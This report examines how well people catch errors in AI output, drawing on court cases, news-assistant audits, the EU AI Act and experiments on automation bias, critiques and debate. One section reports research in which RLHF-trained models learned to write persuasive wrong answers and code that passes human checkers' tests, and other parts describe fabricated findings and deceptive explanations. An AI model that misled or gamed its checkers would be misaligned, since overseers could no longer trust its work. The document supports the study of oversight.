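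After an invented case is found, someone still has to check the claims it was cited to support. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the lawyers removed the fake cases from their filing but kept the statements of law that those cases had supposedly supported. The judge called this a cover-up. A citation checker would have passed the revised filing because it no longer contained any fake citations.

### AI assistants and the news

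Court records contain only the errors that somebody caught. To estimate an error rate, researchers need to check every answer in a sample, including the ones that look fine. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) did this for news. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries.

Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The researchers took the questions from real audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and didn't select them for difficulty. Without knowing which assistant had written each answer, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and added opinions. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead a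 reader.

Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem and 81% had at least a minor one. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

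Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. In one answer, Gemini used a satirical radio segment as evidence about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It credited Radio France, but the link led to a British newspaper's video, which contained none of the information.

The 45% includes missing context and poor links, so it is not a hallucination rate. The assistants were also older than today's, with ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Every prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which may have made sourcing problems more common than in ordinary use. The raters were journalists at broadcasters that compete with these assistants for audiences. Project teams reviewed every problem the journalists rated as significant, which could remove false alarms, but they didn't look for errors the journalists had missed.

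More recent tests are more encouraging. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the company NewsGuard, based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, with mixed results. No chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions, but some gave outdated information or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Some also changed their answers from one day to the next, so checking one answer doesn't verify what the next person will see.

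These studies relied on journalists and fact-checkers who had time to examine each answer. Ordinary readers often don't check. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The EBU cites a BBC survey in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. If the final check is left to readers, it may therefore not happen. When the sourcing is wrong, a visible link may even make the answer look more reliable.

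### A researcher who knew the paper

Some errors are obvious only to someone who already knows the subject. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarize a paper. According to Claude's summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper, which Illingworth had written with a colleague, was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups. It didn't measure memory, and the 27% figure appeared nowhere in it.

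Illingworth says he caught the error only because the paper was his. Another reader would have needed to open the paper to find it, for instance by searching for "27%". He estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and reading the surrounding text perhaps ten.

That extra reading matters more as the errors become subtler. Illingworth says that models have largely stopped giving him invented references, but that their summaries now overstate the source, for example by turning a correlation into a cause. He cites a 2025 study in which three models and human experts summarised the same 100 medical articles. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as the experts' to contain broad generalisations. A doctor who checked only that the article existed and the figures matched could still apply its result to the wrong patients.

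One person's experience can't show how common such errors are, and it has the same bias as the court list. Illingworth could write about the invented finding because he noticed it. If he had asked about a stranger's paper, he might have repeated the 27% without realizing it was invented.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as amended in July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them during use. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. The developer must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

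For the most part, the article requires that a person be able to check outputs, but sets no minimum number of outputs to check or errors to catch. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

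These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives two dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment, education and law enforcement (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

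According to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed these rules mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. Even after 2028, Article 14 probably won't cover a doctor who asks a general chatbot about sotorasib, because classification depends largely on a system's intended use. In that case, the duty to check comes from the doctor's professional obligations.

### When a check is worth its cost

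Nobody can check everything, so people need a rule for deciding what to check. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would catch the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is c + p(1 − d)L, because some errors still get through. The check pays if:

p × d × L > c

Suppose a check catches 80% of errors, an error costs $500 and a check costs $5, about the cost of Illingworth's two minutes at $150 an hour. Checking then saves money if more than 5 / (0.8 × 500), or 1.25%, of such answers are wrong.

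A detector can help people choose which answers to check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the example detector flags 114 answers, including 16 of the wrong ones. The chance of error is 14% for a flagged answer and 0.45% for an unflagged one, so under the rule only the flagged answers are worth checking.

| Policy | Cost of checks | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
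| Check everything | $5,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| Check flagged answers | $570 | $3,600 | $4,170 |

This policy works even though 98 of the 114 flags are false alarms. But if a wrong answer about a patient's drug would cause $50,000 of harm, the threshold falls to 0.0125%, and the doctor should check the unflagged answers too.

The simple version leaves out the harm done when a checker rejects a right answer. If the checker rejects 5% of right answers and each of these mistakes costs $50, the threshold in the first example rises from 1.25% to about 1.9%.

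The rule also depends on whose losses count. A lawyer might expect a $3,000 fine if someone notices an invented citation, but think there is only a 10% chance of that. The expected penalty is then $300, and checking is worthwhile for the lawyer only if more than 2.1% of citations are wrong. If the client stands to lose $50,000, checking is worthwhile at a far lower error rate. This is a good argument for a professional duty to verify, because the person who must check may not bear most of the loss.

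The hardest number to estimate is d. The 80% in these examples is an assumption, and a tired or trusting reader may catch far fewer errors. If d is 20%, the threshold in the first example rises to 5%, and checking all 1,000 answers would cost $5,000 but prevent only $2,000 of losses.

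## Experiments on how well people check model output

A human check helps only if the checker notices errors, and experiments suggest that people often don't. Lay readers did little better than chance at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones, and doctors trained in using AI still made worse diagnoses when its advice contained errors. Warnings, linked sources and arguments from a second model can help people judge the output but can also mislead them.

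### Spotting errors without help

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 Americans answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, along with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants' estimates separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The probabilities therefore contained information about errors that the explanations didn't convey.

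In a second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that varied in length and confidence. Longer explanations made them trust the answers more but didn't help them tell which were right. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers trusted an answer much less when it began with "I am not sure".

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers after seeing the model's. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A checker who doesn't know the subject can remove right answers as well as wrong ones.

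These models are old, and the researchers chose questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants had to judge most answers by reading alone, and were told not to look anything up for the trivia questions. The results are good evidence that an explanation's wording is a poor guide to its accuracy, but they don't show how well people can check answers with a search engine.

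People can do much better on other material. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), 27 participants judged 120 items each and got 84% right. They recognised 86% to 91% of the hallucinations, depending on the type. Since these rates are all above 84%, they apparently erred more often on the items without hallucinations.

Outside experiments, people may mainly notice errors when the answer is visibly poor. In a survey described in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, and 58% of those named poor content quality as the main sign. That sign doesn't help people spot one wrong detail in a fluent, well-organised answer. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

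### Following wrong advice

Checking is harder when the model's answer arrives before the checker has formed a view. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered questions with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

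Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. The table shows the share of questions that participants answered correctly, whether or not they opened the chat.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
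| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

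The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because more than half of the answers were wrong even without it, and its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. Shaw and Nave also infer surrender from the final answer, so they count someone who thought hard and still reached the tempting answer as having surrendered.

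People can gain from a model on average even when they are poor at catching its mistakes. When the chatbot was right half the time, people averaged about 51% accuracy with it and 46% without it. If they behaved the same way at other error rates, access would help whenever the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the group without rewards. But their accuracy with wrong advice was still 19 points lower than when they answered alone, compared with 12 points lower for the other group. Each person answered only one question alone, so the difference between these gaps is uncertain, but there is little sign that the reward made wrong advice less harmful.

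A 30-second time limit in the second experiment lowered accuracy with and without the chatbot. It didn't clearly change how often people followed wrong advice, which was 72% with the limit and 75% without it. A related paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know an answer, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

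### Doctors with AI advice

Expertise and training reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

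Doctors who received AI advice with errors in three cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole difference came from those three cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower. Every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice, so the trial didn't test whether advice with this many errors is worse than none.

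An older experiment with radiologists found a larger effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not involve a language model.

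In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after an AI system called CORA showed them an answer with sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about each question twice, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA.

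The size of the risk depends on the denominator. The 23 harmful changes were 3% of all 736 decisions. But checking matters most when the AI is wrong, and in the 48 cases where CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician gave up the right answer 17 times, or 35%. The denominator also matters in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which tested pathology experts with an AI system that wasn't a language model. It reports an automation bias rate of 7%, based on 38 harmful changes out of all 560 assessments. Only 29 changes were helpful, so when the experts switched to the AI's answer, they were more often wrong than right.

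Doctors also reject good advice. Chanda and colleagues' physicians kept their wrong answer in 36% of the cases where CORA had the right one. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 50 doctors, half of whom could use a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors who could use the model scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with it didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

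### Models trained to win approval

Developers often train models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters miss an error, the model can earn a reward for a convincing wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes models' output harder to check.

The models answered questions about long passages, arguing for each answer, and wrote programs. To check the work, the researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. For the passages, the researchers trained one model on a reward that imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers.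 The programming reward depended on passing two simple tests.

| Task and reward | Checkers' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the share of correct answers barely rose. In the first row, the checkers ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models gave more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the checkers wrote.

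A checker who approves 70% of wrong answers catches only 30%. In the earlier example, where a check costs $5 and an error costs $500, checking would save money only if more than 3.3% of answers were wrong. The threshold is 1.25% for a checker who catches 80% of wrong answers.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues had trained the models. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that the code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored answers during training, wasn't given the passage at all, so it could reward arguments that sounded right without being able to check them.

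Chandna and colleagues then repeated the passage task with the general reward. They supplied the full passages and made other changes, including using a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so access to the passage made a large difference. They didn't repeat the task-specific setting, the programming experiment or the tests with human checkers.

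In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers argue that cutting long inputs is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters can't check long articles in limited time. The second point is a reasonable description of hurried raters. But a model that can't see the passage can't learn to answer correctly, so the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

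The faults matter less for what the experiment shows about human checkers, who had the passage and still approved most of the persuasive wrong answers. They had only three minutes, though, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people at least 15 minutes to read. The results therefore show how well people check persuasive text in a hurry, regardless of how the model came to write it.

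### Warnings, explanations and sources

One remedy is to tell readers how uncertain the model is. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only responses whose wording, such as "I am not sure", matched the model's computed confidence. Readers' trust then followed the answers' accuracy more closely. But readers didn't answer more accurately themselves, because they didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. A warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask a specialist.

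*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning on 72 doctors who had trained in using AI. The doctors assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the warning, which gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and rated each recommendation with a number and a traffic-light color. The ratings were based on the average judgment of three other kinds of model. Doctors who saw the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

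This is encouraging, but the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Other models may also recognise planted errors more easily than mistakes that several models share. A doctor might also trust a wrong diagnosis more with a green light than with no light.

Explanations seem less helpful. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations can strengthen belief in misinformation.

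Chanda and colleagues found that linked sources, which let people check an answer, can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The physicians judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, leaving aside whether they thought the answer was right. The table divides their decisions by whether they found at least one supporting source.

| What the physician did | Found a supporting source | Found none |
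|---|---|---|
| Replaced a wrong answer with CORA's right one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

CORA was still more likely to be right when physicians found a supporting source. It was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found one, compared with 65.8% when they didn't. But the physicians were poor at rejecting the 7.1% of supported answers that were wrong.

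Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supporting and unsupporting sources at random, so the table doesn't prove that the sources changed the physicians' minds. A physician who already found the answer persuasive may have read the source more generously. The figures for wrong answers also rest on only 48 decisions. Even so, the gap is large enough to doubt that a link alone is a good safeguard.

### Critiques and debate

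Another way to help a checker is to have a model point out possible errors. In 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* reported that people found more flaws in answers when they could read a model's critiques. Most of the flaws they reported came directly from the critiques, and these were about as numerous as the flaws people found without help. People with critiques therefore seem to have found fewer flaws by themselves than unaided checkers did. If so, they may be more likely to miss a flaw that the model misses.

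In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise code. These critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and reviewers preferred their critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring model errors. The critics also invented bugs that could mislead a programmer into changing correct code. People working with the critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone but reported fewer invented ones, so their main contribution was to reject false alarms.

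In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them, whereas a critique comes from only one side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19, using some judges who accepted the scientific consensus and others who doubted it. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges who accepted the consensus, the adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

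Debate's advantage over a single adviser depends on how often the adviser is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier version of the test in which the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. In another study it cites, judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. A chatbot that usually gives the right answer would be a better adviser than one that is wrong half the time, so debate would probably have less of an advantage over it.

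Debate also requires one side to argue for the wrong answer, and that side can persuade the judge. After the COVID-19 debates, the judges were still wrong about 30% of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that replacing human judges with a weaker model would lose the benefit of debate. In one of its tests, people deliberated with two models that argued for opposite sides over three turns of at most 50 words. Such short exchanges may not resemble a dispute about a long legal brief or a patient's full history.

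### Answers that are easy or hard to check

Checking is easiest when it takes fewer steps than producing the answer. Confirming a reported bug is usually quicker than searching a program for one, which helps explain why people could reject the critics' false alarms. A proof checker can verify a proof that took months to find. A doctor who wants to know whether sotorasib targets G12C or G12D needs only one reliable reference.

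An overview of all the trials of sotorasib is much harder to check. Even if every figure is right, the overview may leave out an unfavourable trial or give a weak one too much importance. To find out, the doctor would have to search for the trials and read them, which is much of the work of writing the overview. A doctor who isn't trained to judge a trial's design could read them all and still not know whether the conclusion was sound.

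According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. They don't always check when it is easy, either. In the bat-and-ball problem, one addition rules out the tempting answer of 10 cents, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Many of the questions Shaw and Nave used have similarly simple checks, yet participants usually followed the chatbot's wrong answers.

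### Time spent and time saved

Trials that recorded time give mixed results. In Goh and colleagues' 2024 trial, doctors with the language model took an average of 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for doctors without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *AI Consilium* describes a 2025 trial by the same lead researcher in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on managing patients' care but took longer. Neither set of results separates the time spent checking the model from the time spent reading the case and writing an answer.

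Checking for longer doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. In a study by Wen and colleagues, programmers spent slightly longer checking programs a model wrote after training than those it wrote before (558 seconds against 540). They also wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. The faulty programs could pass the extra tests.

A simple calculation gives the point at which checking uses up the time saved:

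time saved = (time to write it yourself) − (time to get and read the draft) − (number of checks × time per check)

Suppose a memo takes 90 minutes to write, and a model's draft takes 10 minutes to request and read. Illingworth estimates that opening a source and confirming a figure takes two minutes. At that rate, using the draft saves time if it needs fewer than 40 checks. If each check takes ten minutes because the writer also reads the surrounding text, it must need fewer than 8. Using a model will usually save time on a short letter with one reference, but not on a literature review with 50 references if somebody checks them all properly.

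### From short experiments to everyday work

Most of these experiments had far higher error rates than users of a current model are likely to see. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and both trials with planted errors put errors in three of six cases. Researchers do this because, if only 2% of answers were wrong, they would need about 2,500 answers to observe how people handled 50 errors. But people may stop checking after seeing hundreds of correct answers, and an hour-long experiment can't measure that.

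Other differences could make professionals do better at work. A doctor can examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait for a test result, and a mistake could have far more serious consequences than losing a 20-cent bonus. Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that rewards and feedback make people reject more bad advice. But its participants learned at once whether each answer was right, whereas a lawyer may not find out for months, if ever, that a brief misstated a precedent.

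The medical trials also used written questions or images with known answers, and none of the trials described here tested lawyers checking a brief. The trials' figures are therefore a poor guide to how many errors a particular hospital or law firm will catch. An organisation could measure that directly by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many its reviewers find, as long as it removes any they miss before anyone relies on the drafts.
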